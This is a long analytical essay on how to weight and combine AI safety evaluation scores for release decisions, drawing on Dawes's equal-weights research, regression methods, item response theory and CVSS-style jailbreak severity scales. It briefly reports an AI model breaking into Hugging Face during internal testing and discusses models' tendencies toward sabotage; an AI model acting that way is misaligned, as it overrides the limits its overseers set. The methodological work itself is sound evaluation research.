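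A "model of the judges" is a regression that predicts an expert's judgments. Researchers then use the formula in place of the expert, which Dawes calls bootstrapping. The formulas beat the experts they imitated in all five rows. The usual explanation was that a formula captures the expert's policy but leaves out the inconsistency caused by things like context or irrelevant details.

Dawes and Corrigan tested that explanation by drawing weights at random, fixing only the sign of each so that every variable moved the prediction in the right direction. They built 10,000 such formulas for each data set, and on average these did about as well as the models of the judges. So the experts' implicit weights had added little beyond the direction of each variable, and most of the gain came from applying any reasonable formula consistently.

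Equal weights beat the judges, their models and the average random formula in every row. They also beat cross-validated regression, which estimates weights on some cases and tests them on others, in three of the four rows that include it. The exception is the psychiatric data, where researchers had hundreds of patients from which to estimate the weights.

The table's evidence is more limited than its five rows suggest. Two rows concern the same 90 students, so their last three columns are identical. The admissions committee's 0.19 is based on only 23 students, because the committee changed its rating scale from year to year. Many of the judges were students themselves. Dawes answered the complaint about poor judges by looking at the best ones. Only five of the 29 clinicians did better than equal weights, and none of the Illinois students did.

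The result of Libby's (1976) study of bank lending, an apparent counterexample, depended on how the variables were scaled. Libby asked 43 loan officers which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time on average, and models of their judgments 72%. Some of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when Goldberg rescaled them and repeated the analysis, 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they were based on. Predictions from a single ratio, assets to liabilities, were right for 80% of the firms.

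In all these comparisons, the formula and the expert had the same codable information. A safety reviewer usually has more, such as transcripts and knowledge of how a test went wrong. Dawes's evidence bears directly on how well the reviewer would combine the scores, but much less on how much the extra information would help.

### A choice with no outcome to check

Frontier AI has no record of catastrophes from which to estimate weights. Dawes considered a similar problem in graduate admissions. Schools would like to admit people who will flourish professionally, but they have no precise measure of that, and even with one they would have to wait 20 years for the results. They still have a fair idea of which indicators are associated with professional success. Dawes asked why they should rely on intuition just because they lack an outcome measure, when they could standardise those indicators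 and add them.

His practical example is a dispute over police bullets. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed ammunition with hollow-point bullets, which they said were better at stopping a person from firing back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that these bullets caused far worse injuries. Each side brought ballistics experts, and the debate turned to which bullet to choose, mixing social aims with physics.

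Hammond and Adelman (1976) separated them. They asked the policymakers what mattered, and the answers were stopping effectiveness, the risk of serious injury, and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those three dimensions without deciding how much each should count. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The bullet chosen this way was better at stopping people and less likely to injure them than the standard bullet, and the City Council accepted it.

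Equal weights only partly explain the success. All but eight of the bullets could be ruled out because some other bullet was at least as good on both stopping power and harm, and better on at least one. Any set of positive weights would have picked one of the remaining eight. Equal weights were also less neutral than they looked, because the two kinds of harm were almost perfectly correlated, and counting both gave harm about twice the weight of stopping power.

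A developer choosing among several packages of safeguards could likewise discard any package that is worse than another on everything and then add up the scores of the rest. Deciding whether to release one finished model is harder, because there may be no alternative that is better in every respect.

### Why the weights matter so little

Suppose a safety suite has five standardised tests, each pair has a correlation of 0.5, and the true weights are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The developer doesn't know these weights and gives every test a weight of 1. The correlation between the sum using the true weights and the sum using equal weights shows how much accuracy the developer loses. It equals the covariance of the two sums, a measure of how far they move together, divided by the square root of the product of their variances.

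Each standardised test has a covariance of 1 with itself and 0.5 with each of the other four, so its covariance with the equal-weight sum is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The true weights add up to 15, which gives

covariance = 15 × 3 = 45

variance of the equal-weight sum = 5 × 3 = 15

The variance of the ideal sum has two parts. The squared weights contribute 25 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 55. The overlaps between different tests contribute half of (15² − 55), or 85, for a total of 140. The correlation is therefore

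45 / √(15 × 140) ≈ 0.98

The developer gives the least important test five times too much weight relative to the most important one, but still gets nearly the same ranking of models. This is because correlated tests partly measure the same thing, and any weighted sum with positive weights includes what they share.

Equal weights reduce the correlation with the outcome by the same proportion. If the ideal weights are the best-fitting ones and their sum has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome, the equal-weight sum's correlation with the outcome is 0.98 × 0.50 = 0.49. In Dawes's table, dividing the equal-weight correlation by the regression correlation therefore gives the correlation between the two sets of predictions. This is 0.60 / 0.69 ≈ 0.87 in the Illinois row, but only 0.74 in the psychiatric row, where equal weights predicted clearly worse than regression.

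Wilks noticed in 1938 that different weighted sums of positively correlated variables resemble each other, and Wainer (1976) investigated the same effect. Dawes calls it a "flat maximum" because accuracy falls only slowly as the weights move away from the best ones. Einhorn and Hogarth (1975) studied when estimated weights predict better than equal ones, which depends on the sample size, how predictable the outcome is, and how the predictors correlate with each other.

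Dawes also proves that the equal-weight sum must do better than the average test taken alone. If k tests have an average correlation of v with the outcome and r with each other, their equal-weight sum has a correlation with the outcome of

kv / √(k + k(k − 1)r)

When r is 1, the tests are copies of one another, the denominator is k, and the sum is no better than a typical test. As r falls, the denominator shrinks and the sum improves. With v = 0.3, the sum of five tests reaches 1.5/√15 ≈ 0.39 when r = 0.5 and 1.5/√5 ≈ 0.67 when r = 0. Equal weights beat the average random formula for the same reason, since averaging many random formulas gives an equal-weight formula.

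When the tests in a suite overlap less, they provide more information together, but the choice of weights also matters more.

### Where equal weights fail

Now suppose the five tests are uncorrelated and one of them really matters, so that the true weights are 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The covariance is just the sum of the weights, 14. The variances are 5 and 100 + 4 = 104, so the correlation is

14 / √(5 × 104) ≈ 0.61

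The developer would do much better to drop four tests and keep only the important one, which has a correlation of 10/√104 ≈ 0.98 with the ideal sum. Applying both sets of weights to both patterns of correlation shows how the two problems interact.

| True weights | Uncorrelated tests | Pairwise correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 10, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

Equal weights perform worse when one test dominates, but moderate correlation between the tests removes much of that loss, because the four minor tests can then roughly substitute for the dominant one.

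Even when the equal-weight sum has a correlation of 0.98 with the ideal sum, it can miss rare cases. Suppose both sums follow a bell curve and each flags the 5% of models it scores as most worrying. The equal-weight sum then misses about one in six of the models that the ideal sum flags. At a correlation of 0.61, it misses about two thirds.

Giving a test the wrong sign can distort the combined score more than giving it the wrong size of weight. If the developer in the first example reverses the most important test, so that a worrying result counts as reassuring, the correlation with the ideal sum falls from 0.98 to 0.80. This is why Dawes and Corrigan still needed the correct signs when they made up the sizes of their weights.

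Strong negative correlations are worse still. Take two tests, X and Y, and two reviewers who disagree about which deserves double weight. One uses 2X + Y and the other X + 2Y. If r is the correlation between the tests, the correlation between the reviewers' scores is

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

When r is 0.5, their scores have a correlation of 0.93, so the reviewers mostly agree. The correlation falls to 0.80 when the tests are uncorrelated and to 0.50 when r is −0.5. When r is −0.8, the correlation is zero, so one reviewer's level of concern about a model has no linear relationship to the other's. Equal weights would then be a compromise between two uncorrelated sets of scores.

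### Which conditions a safety suite meets

Equal weights therefore need tests whose direction is known, no single test that dominates, and no strong negative correlations. Dawes adds that each variable should have a "conditionally monotone" relationship with the outcome, meaning that a higher value predicts a higher outcome whatever the values of the other variables. The relationship does not have to be linear.

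The direction of a dangerous-capability evaluation is mostly clear, since a model that writes better attack code is more dangerous, other things being equal. The direction is less clear for propensity evaluations. Astra's lower number of flags could mean better behaviour or less evidence, and a formula's designers don't know whether to give that test a positive or negative weight until someone settles which it is.

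**A monotone relation.** Capability and propensity may multiply instead of adding, because a tendency to sabotage matters more in a more capable model. An equally weighted sum can still track danger closely. The experimenters who assigned values to ellipses used a formula made up entirely of products, and an equally weighted sum still had a correlation of 0.97 with those values. Similarly, if danger is capability times propensity, and the two scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, their sum has a correlation of about 0.93 with danger.

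The errors are largest when scores are near 0 or 1. A model that scores 1 on capability and 0 on propensity has the same sum as one that scores 0.5 on both, but their products are 0 and 0.25. The calculation also leaves out misuse, where even an obedient model can be very dangerous.

The case for equal weights depends on no single test being much better than the rest, and this condition often fails for capability thresholds. For example, expert assessments come much closer to OpenAI's definition of the Critical level in cybersecurity than any exam does. Giving four quizzes the same weight as an expert assessment would dilute the best evidence. Equal weights are easier to defend in a suite of many similar tests, none of which comes close to the real task.

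**No strong negative correlations.** Scores on tests within one domain tend to rise together as models improve, but capability and propensity scores may not. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at hacking, yet less inclined to go after off-limits targets. Two models can't establish a correlation, but if developers keep making their models both more capable and better behaved, capability scores will rise while propensity scores fall, where higher is more worrying for both. The choice of weights would then largely decide whether each new model looks safer or more dangerous than the last.

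The mathematics thus supports equal weights for combining several biology tests into one biology score, but gives much weaker support for adding that score to a measure of honesty. OpenAI rates each category separately, which is consistent with this, though the company doesn't give this mathematical reason for doing so.

Near-duplicate tests cause the same problem as the two kinds of harm in Denver. Suppose a suite has four biology tests with pairwise correlations of 0.8, and one propensity test unrelated to them. The equal-weight total correlates 0.97 with the biology subtotal and only 0.26 with the propensity test. Standardising the biology subtotal before adding it to the propensity score makes both correlations 0.71. The designers have to decide which tests to group together, and that decision changes the weights more than most arguments about them would.

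### Fixed formulas in computer security

Security teams already use fixed formulas to rate severity. The best known is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. An analyst answers multiple-choice questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, needs an account, or could read confidential data. The formula turns each answer into a fixed number.

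CVSS version 3.1 uses a formula that mixes multiplication and addition, rather than an equal-weight sum. It multiplies the numbers for ease of exploitation together, calculates a separate figure for the damage, and in the standard case adds the two. A flaw that anyone can exploit over a network, without an account or a victim's help, and that gives complete control of the affected system scores 9.8 (Critical). The same flaw scores 6.8 (Medium) if the attacker needs physical access to the machine. Version 4.0 instead uses a lookup table based on experts' comparisons of different kinds of flaw.

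Two analysts who give the same answers get the same score, but they may answer differently. The score's decimals also imply more precision than the answers have, since the answers are only categories such as "low" and "high". A more basic criticism is that organisations treat the base score as a measure of risk, when it measures only how severe a flaw is. It leaves out the probability that anyone will exploit the flaw and the importance of the affected machine to its owner. A flaw rated 9.8 on an isolated test computer may be less urgent than one rated 6.8 on a hospital server. Security specialists have since built the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability of exploitation from data, and decision trees that lead to an action instead of a number.

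The same approach has now been proposed for AI safeguards. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that nobody will ever fully solve jailbreaks, so organisations need a standard way to describe their severity and decide what to deal with first. The Frontier Model Forum, whose six member firms include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, proposed such a scale in November 2026. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), it resembles CVSS and grades a jailbreak by the capability an attacker gains, its scope and how easy it is to deploy.

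Anthropic had published its own early draft by July, when Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, described it as a way for companies and governments to discuss these risks. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different tasks it works on;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack;
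- how easily an attacker could obtain it.

The four unweighted scores add up to an initial severity level from 0 to 4. But if the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, scoring stops and the level is 0, however easy the technique is to find. This exception handles a case where Dawes's condition fails, because the other three axes make no difference when the gain is zero.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. On such a scale, adding points can represent multiplying the danger. If each extra point on any axis tripled the danger, two extra points would multiply it by nine, whichever axes they came from. A developer could combine capability with propensity in the same way if it had some basis for estimating how much each point multiplies the danger. It would also need a special rule for zero, because no score on such a scale represents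 a complete absence of danger.

The sum also sets only a minimum level. Reviewers may raise the final level, for instance if a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon, but they cannot lower it. Experts can therefore correct the formula only when it underestimates a case, so mistakes will mostly be on the cautious side. That makes sense when missing a severe jailbreak is far worse than overreacting to a mild one.

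### What the formula leaves to judgment

Even with fixed weights, someone has to choose the tests. The Safety Index, launched on December 1 and described in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), uses a fixed formula to combine five evaluations of whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. By design, it leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, where much depends on context. That may be sensible for a first version, but it gives those harms a weight of zero, as OpenAI did when it dropped persuasion from its framework.

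The Safety Index also shows a case where weights matter. Artificial Analysis averages the refusal rate on harmful requests with the rate of helpful answers to harmless ones, giving refusals more weight. It includes both rates because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. Stricter safeguards tend to raise the first rate and lower the second, so this is close to the two reviewers' problem with negatively correlated tests. Suppose one model refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while another refuses 90% and answers 95%. With equal weights, the second model scores higher, by 92.5 to 84. If refusals count four times as much, the first scores higher, by 92.4 to 91. The right ratio depends on how bad a harmful answer is compared with an unnecessary refusal, which can't be determined from facts about the two models.

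Scaling also involves choices, because adding several stronger models to the reference group can make an unchanged model look less worrying. Scores on Anthropic's jailbreak scale explicitly depend on a similar comparison, with the tools available at the time. In its example, a jailbreak that helped a model find the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021 would be severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak scores 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. Comparing with current tools is reasonable for judging what one jailbreak adds, but in a release decision it could hide a rise in overall danger, because each new model would add only a little to what attackers already had.

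The cut-off is the hardest choice, and one of Dawes's own arguments counts against using his evidence for release decisions. Remus and Jenicke had objected in 1978 that correlations don't reflect how serious different mistakes are. Dawes replied that most social choices are comparative. A graduate school with a fixed number of places, for example, needs to rank its applicants correctly, and a correlation is a good measure of how well a formula does that. But a release decision is absolute, because the developer has to know whether this particular model is safe enough, and a formula can rank every model correctly even when none of them is safe enough.

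Equal weights can't determine that line, which depends on the break-even probability. Dawes knew of universities that used a formula for admissions, but even they used it only for initial screening, and people made the final selection from the applicants above the cut-off.

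## Learned weights: methods and the data they need

Equal weights predict badly when one test is far more informative than the rest, or when several tests measure the same thing. A developer with enough past cases could detect both problems and adjust the weights. The methods are mature and take little computation, but most of them require data on how each past case turned out.

### Tests that share a label but little else

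One reason to learn weights is that tests differ more than their names suggest. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Benchmarks on the same safety topic often produced quite different rankings. Among capability benchmarks, by contrast, reasoning tests often agreed as closely with knowledge tests as with one another. Accuracy on BBQ, a social bias test, tracked reasoning scores more closely than it tracked other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias test in the results companies publish with a new model, so a developer who gave it full weight might mostly be rewarding better reasoning.

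Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a stranger case in R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of an AI agent's actions and labels them safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are right. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, for an F1 of

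2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69

Five of the 21 real models scored lower than the useless program, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. An equal-weight rule would give the useless program full credit for its score. A regression on real outcomes might catch the problem, because it gives weight to a test only if the test's score helps predict what happened.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed up to 192 models' answers to eight safety benchmarks. Within every benchmark, some questions separated the models roughly ten times as sharply as others. On several benchmarks, the researchers could estimate a model's full score from about ten questions by choosing each one based on the model's earlier answers, which cut the cost of evaluation by 97–99%.

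### Regression, and how shrinkage leads back to equal weights

To learn weights by ordinary regression, a developer collects past cases, each with its standardised test results z and a measured outcome y. Any set of weights gives a prediction for each case. Regression picks the weights that make the total squared error as small as possible:

minimise Σ (y − w₁z₁ − … − wₖzₖ)²

If the outcome is a yes or a no, such as whether a model contributed to an attack, logistic regression turns the weighted sum S into a probability:

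p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + S))

The constant a reflects how common the outcome is, so the developer can compare p directly with the break-even probability, D/(D + H). An equal-weight total doesn't allow this comparison.

Regression also accounts for overlap between tests, so nobody has to group them by hand. Suppose three tests each have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. Two are near-duplicates, correlated at 0.9 with each other, and the third is uncorrelated with both. Equal weights give the duplicated skill two thirds of the total. Regression gives the duplicates 0.26 each and the third test 0.50, so the two skills count about the same. The share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for (R²) rises from 0.47 with equal weights to 0.51 with regression.

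But near-duplicate tests make these ideal weights hard to estimate. The standard error of each duplicate's weight is about 2.3 times what it would be if the two tests were unrelated. In a small sample, regression may give one duplicate a large positive weight and the other a negative one, because that happens to fit the cases at hand. *Model complexity* attributes Dawes's results largely to the fact that equal weights, though biased, are less affected by random variation in the data. It also describes a 1999 comparison by Czerlinski and colleagues on 20 prediction problems. A rule that learned only which clue was most reliable, and used the next one only to break ties, did at least as well as regression.

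Ridge regression is a compromise. It adds a penalty for large weights:

minimise Σ (y − w₁z₁ − … − wₖzₖ)² + λ(w₁² + … + wₖ²)

The analyst usually chooses λ by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that predicts held-out cases best. Dividing λ by the number of cases gives k, and the ridge weight for each test j then satisfies

(1 + k)wⱼ + (sum over the other tests i of rᵢⱼwᵢ) = vⱼ

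where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between two tests and vⱼ is the test's covariance with the outcome.

In the earlier five-test suite, the true weights are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the pairwise correlations are 0.5. The most important test has a covariance with the outcome of 5 + 0.5 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 10. The least important has 1 + 0.5 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2) = 8, because it is correlated with the other four.

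| Penalty | Weights | Largest divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 (ordinary regression) | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
| k = 2 | 2.2, 2.0, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 | 1.57 |
| k very large | in proportion to 10, 9.5, 9, 8.5, 8 | 1.25 |

At k = 2 the weights add up to 9 instead of 15. The smaller total alone wouldn't change how the formula ranks models, but the weights also get closer together. With a heavy penalty, each test counts in proportion to its own relationship with the outcome, which gives nearly equal weights when the tests overlap. A developer can pull the weights toward exact equality by penalising their distance from their average instead of from zero. With little data, this produces Dawes's formula, and the weights move away from it only when the evidence is strong. So the dispute between equal and learned weights is partly about how large λ should be.

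A heavy penalty is not always best. *Validity Concentration Formula Validation* tests a formula that forecasts the predictive accuracy of ridge regression, equal weights and a third alternative, so that an analyst can decide when to abandon ordinary regression.

### Small whole-number scores

Learned weights need not be long decimals in a program that nobody can inspect. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, propose a method they call select-regress-and-round:

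1. Select a few predictors, adding whichever improves the fit most at each step.
2. Fit a logistic regression to those predictors, with a penalty that can shrink weak weights to zero.
3. Rescale the weights to a small range, such as −3 to 3, and round them to whole numbers.

Their main example is bail, for which they chose the two predictors themselves: a defendant's age and number of missed court dates. A 22-year-old gets 6 points for age and a 35-year-old gets 2, and one missed date adds 6 points. With a cut-off of 10.5, the rule sets bail for the 22-year-old with one missed date (12 points) and releases the 35-year-old with the same record (8 points).

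Jung and colleagues estimated that this rule would release 84% of defendants without bail, compared with the judges' 69%, while the share who failed to appear would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. It did about as well as a random forest, a more complex method that averaged many decision trees and used 64 pieces of information.

On 22 public datasets, they compared the methods by AUC, the probability that a formula ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Rules with at most five predictors and whole-number weights from −3 to 3 averaged 87%, and the random forest averaged 92%. To explain why the gap is so small, Jung and colleagues treat simplification as random noise added to a better score. If both groups' scores follow bell curves, and the noise has γ times the variance found within each group, the AUC falls from A to

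Φ(Φ⁻¹(A) / √(1 + γ))

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. Noise with a quarter of the within-group variance lowers an AUC of 90% to 87%. Noise with the same variance as the scores lowers it to 82%.

Rounding weights after fitting can worsen a score, particularly its match with actual risk. In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2016) instead search the whole-number scores directly. Their program minimises logistic regression's prediction error plus a penalty for each predictor used, and it can determine whether any better score exists under the same restrictions. A safety team could add other restrictions, such as requiring that a worrying result never lower the total. Ustun and Rudin report best-in-class performance within minutes in their tests on public datasets. The extra optimisation may not matter much for yes-or-no accuracy. When Jung and colleagues compared their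 method with SLIM, a related program by Ustun and Rudin, both averaged 86% accuracy.

Ustun and Rudin also describe a medical score, CHADS₂, that falls between fixed and learned weights. A panel of experts chose its points: one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of at least 75, and two for a previous stroke. Each total has an estimated risk of stroke, from 1.9% at zero points to 18.2% at six. An AI developer could easily copy the points system but not the percentages, because those rest on data about which patients went on to have strokes.

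### Learning without an outcome

Latent-trait models avoid the need for outcomes. They use the pattern of scores to infer a hidden quality, and item response theory, which educational testers developed for exams, is the best-known family. In the version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, the probability that a model gives the safe answer to a question is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is the S-shaped logistic curve. The model's level of the trait is θ, the question's difficulty is b, and its discrimination a describes how sharply it separates models. If a model's θ is one unit above the difficulty, it gives the safe answer 73% of the time when a is 1 and 95% of the time when a is 3.

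The discriminations act as learned weights. To estimate θ, the method adds up the discrimination, a, of every question the model answered safely. If every a were the same, this would be the ordinary percentage score, but equal values of a did not fit the data on any of the eight safety benchmarks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, applies nearly the same curve to whole benchmarks. In the paper behind it, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model a score as

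score = σ(α(C − D))

with C for the model's capability, D for the benchmark's difficulty and α for its slope. They estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with a ridge-type penalty. Two models need not have taken the same tests, provided that other models connect the tests they did take. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI currently sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

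On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted curves had an average R² of 0.81. The capability estimates also tracked METR's time horizon, which was not used in the fit. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a set success rate. The estimates had an R² of 0.85 with the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 0.62 for the single benchmarks with enough data. Pooling many tests this way works for measuring general capability.

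Anthropic has used a version of the index in a release decision. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it combined hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, to see whether its models were improving faster than before. Progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the company split the trend line. Its threshold for automated research refers to a doubling caused by AI itself, and Anthropic attributed the gains to human research after interviewing the people responsible for them. It found that the model had not crossed the threshold. The largest factor in that finding was that staff used the model every day and did not think it could replace senior researchers. Anthropic also warned that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could have raised or lowered the score.

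A deeper difficulty is that the hidden trait may not reflect danger. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten well-known benchmarks. That factor looks like general ability. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* more sceptically describes the trait in Epoch AI's index as a tendency to score highly across benchmarks. On either reading, a test gets weight when its results agree with those of the other tests, but danger may lie in something the tests don't share. If only one test in a suite measured skill at designing pathogens, and its results were unrelated to the rest, a one-trait model would largely ignore it. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model can get a low general score yet be very capable in its own field,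 and it publishes a separate index for cybersecurity.

Restricting the model to safety benchmarks only partly helps. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that many of them correlate highly with general capability. Others measure how cautious a model is. In the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, one trait explained 47% of the variation between models' results on the eight benchmarks, and three traits together explained 77%. They named one of the three "refusal strictness". Models that scored well on its harmful-request tests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations of about −0.7. A model can therefore raise its score on this trait by refusing more requests, whether or not they are harmful.

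A latent-trait score is best suited to turning results on individual test items into a score. Judging how much danger that score implies takes what Irregular calls threat modelling, in which people work out what level of capability an attack would need. In Irregular's example, a model that can only write convincing phishing emails is irrelevant to the threat of fully autonomous attacks on large corporate networks, but even basic skill at moving through a network changes that assessment dramatically.

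### What to fit the weights to

Regression needs an outcome to predict, and no AI release has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind that the frameworks describe. If the outcome is "no catastrophe" in every past case, regression will set every weight to zero and predict that no model is ever dangerous. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) preferred to model capability thresholds because there was too little data on harms to make risk thresholds practical. A developer who wants learned weights has to use a substitute outcome.

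Human uplift trials come closest to an experiment. Researchers give one group a model and another only ordinary tools, then compare how far each gets on a relevant task. The difference measures the model's causal effect, which no other stand-in does. But each trial yields only one outcome per model. Anthropic also says it may skip trials for models that don't push the frontier, so the missing cases would not be a random sample. The tasks are also substitutes for real misuse. For Anthropic's September 2026 card, five PhD biologists, each paired with an expert on language models, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. The two teams with relevant specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists'.

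The choice of task matters because the two trials that CSIS described, one on writing a virology protocol and one on doing the laboratory work, had different results. Weights fitted to success at writing protocols would favour tests of knowledge, which might have little to do with success in the laboratory. Uplift trials also leave out the intent of real attackers and anything a misaligned model might do on its own.

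Incidents after release involve real harm, but developers can observe them only under the release decisions they made. A model that a company withholds has no record of public use. Jung and colleagues had the same problem with bail, since nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have appeared in court. Safeguards can also distort the data. If models with high biology scores get the strictest safeguards, they may cause fewer incidents than weaker models, and a naive regression would wrongly associate biological skill with a safer model.

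Jung and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes from those of similar defendants whom judges had treated differently. They could do this because they had 165,000 cases, and because some judges released more than 90% of defendants while others released only half. There are far fewer frontier models, and it is rare to find two similar models of which one was released and the other was not. A dataset of incidents after release would also exclude the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal testing.

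Developers detect more cases of misuse, but the number they record depends on how many people use a model, which models attackers prefer and how good the monitoring is. A popular model with careful monitoring will have a worse record than an obscure one with none, and developers have no logs from people who run a downloaded model on their own machines. Common crimes would also far outnumber rare ones in the data. If nearly all recorded cases are fraud, the weights will predict fraud, and the abilities that help a swindler, such as fluent writing, are not the ones that help someone build a weapon.

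The remaining source of data is past expert decisions. A developer could take every model its safety group has reviewed and fit weights that reproduce the group's findings. The result would be a model of the judges, like those in Dawes's table, which all outperformed the people they imitated. It would show how much each test had counted in practice, and reviewers could use it to check whether they were about to depart from their own precedents.

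A formula trained on experts' past decisions would also learn their mistakes. OpenAI's staff underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face, and a formula trained on their earlier decisions would probably have underestimated it too. Another problem is that some labels are precautionary. Anthropic treats several models as having CB-1 capabilities because it can't be sure that they lack them, and a regression trained on those labels would count the models as having them. Experts also disagree with each other. The chemist who rated the September model's help at 0 reviewed it alongside two others who thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert's.

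Einhorn's cancer formula worked because he fitted it to how long the patients lived. If he had fitted it to the doctors' overall severity ratings, it would have reproduced their errors.

### The number of cases

Suppose that a developer nevertheless finds a good criterion. Learned weights will fit the past cases better than they predict new ones, because some of what they fit is noise. Walker (2007), in *Estimation Methods for Cross-Validation Prediction Accuracy*, gives a formula published by Browne in 1975 for how well they should do on new cases:

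expected R² = [(N − p − 3)ρ⁴ + ρ²] / [(N − 2p − 2)ρ² + p]

N is the number of past cases, p is the number of tests, and ρ² is the R² that perfect weights would achieve in the whole population. Walker uses the sample's R² for ρ², which makes the answers somewhat optimistic. In an invented example, ρ² can be assumed.

For the suite of five tests, let ρ² be 0.5. The formula then simplifies to

expected R² = (N − 6) / (2N − 4)

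The learned weights have an expected R² of 14/36, or 0.39, with 20 cases and 44/96, or 0.46, with 50. Equal weights achieve 0.48 with no cases, because the square of their correlation with the ideal sum is about 0.964, and half of that is 0.482. The learned weights need 114 cases to match this (108/224 = 0.482).

That number depends heavily on how wrong equal weights are to begin with.

| True weights | Correlation between tests | R² with equal weights | Cases needed to match it |
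|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 114 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0.41 | 24 |
| 10, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 21 |

If one test dominates, learned weights outperform fixed weights after about 20 cases. They need many more cases when the outcome is hard to predict. In the first row, lowering ρ² from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the crossover from 114 cases to 435. All these figures assume that scores and outcomes follow bell curves. This assumption favors learned weights, because a rare yes-or-no outcome provides much less information per case.

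Small samples have misled researchers comparing safety tests. In Wang and colleagues' first results, from seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge seemed less safe on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. The rank correlation was −0.64, but with 18 models it was +0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A developer who had set weights from the first seven models would have allowed for a trade-off that didn't appear in the larger sample.

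For catastrophes themselves, the limit comes from a simpler calculation. If each release independently has a probability p of causing one, the chance of seeing none in n releases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, the risk per release could still be as high as about 6% after 50 releases without a disaster. If a wrong release is a thousand times worse than a wrong delay, the break-even probability of disaster is about 0.1%. Showing that the average risk is below that would take about 3,000 releases without a disaster. Even then, the developer would not know which tests predict disasters, because there would be none to compare with the safe cases.

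### Related models

The rule of three also assumes that releases are independent, but frontier models are not. One model often shares data, code and training methods with the next, and the same people test both. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole families of models when they calculated their margins of error. In the study by Wang and colleagues, removing a single developer's models could change the correlation from +0.02 to as low as −0.22 or as high as +0.39. A large model count can hide this overlap. For example, the index in Anthropic's April card draws on about 300 models, but it counts different configurations of one model separately.

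A standard adjustment gives a rough idea of the loss. If n releases come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between outcomes within a group, they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent releases. Suppose that five developers each release ten models and r is 0.5. The 50 releases are then worth about nine, and the upper bound on the risk rises from about 6% to about 28%.

No adjustment of this kind helps when the model under review is more capable than every model in the records. This is often the case, and the developer then has to extrapolate. For example, a hundred harmless releases of models that couldn't design a pathogen are weak evidence that it would be safe to release the first model able to do so.

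### Priors, pooling and near misses

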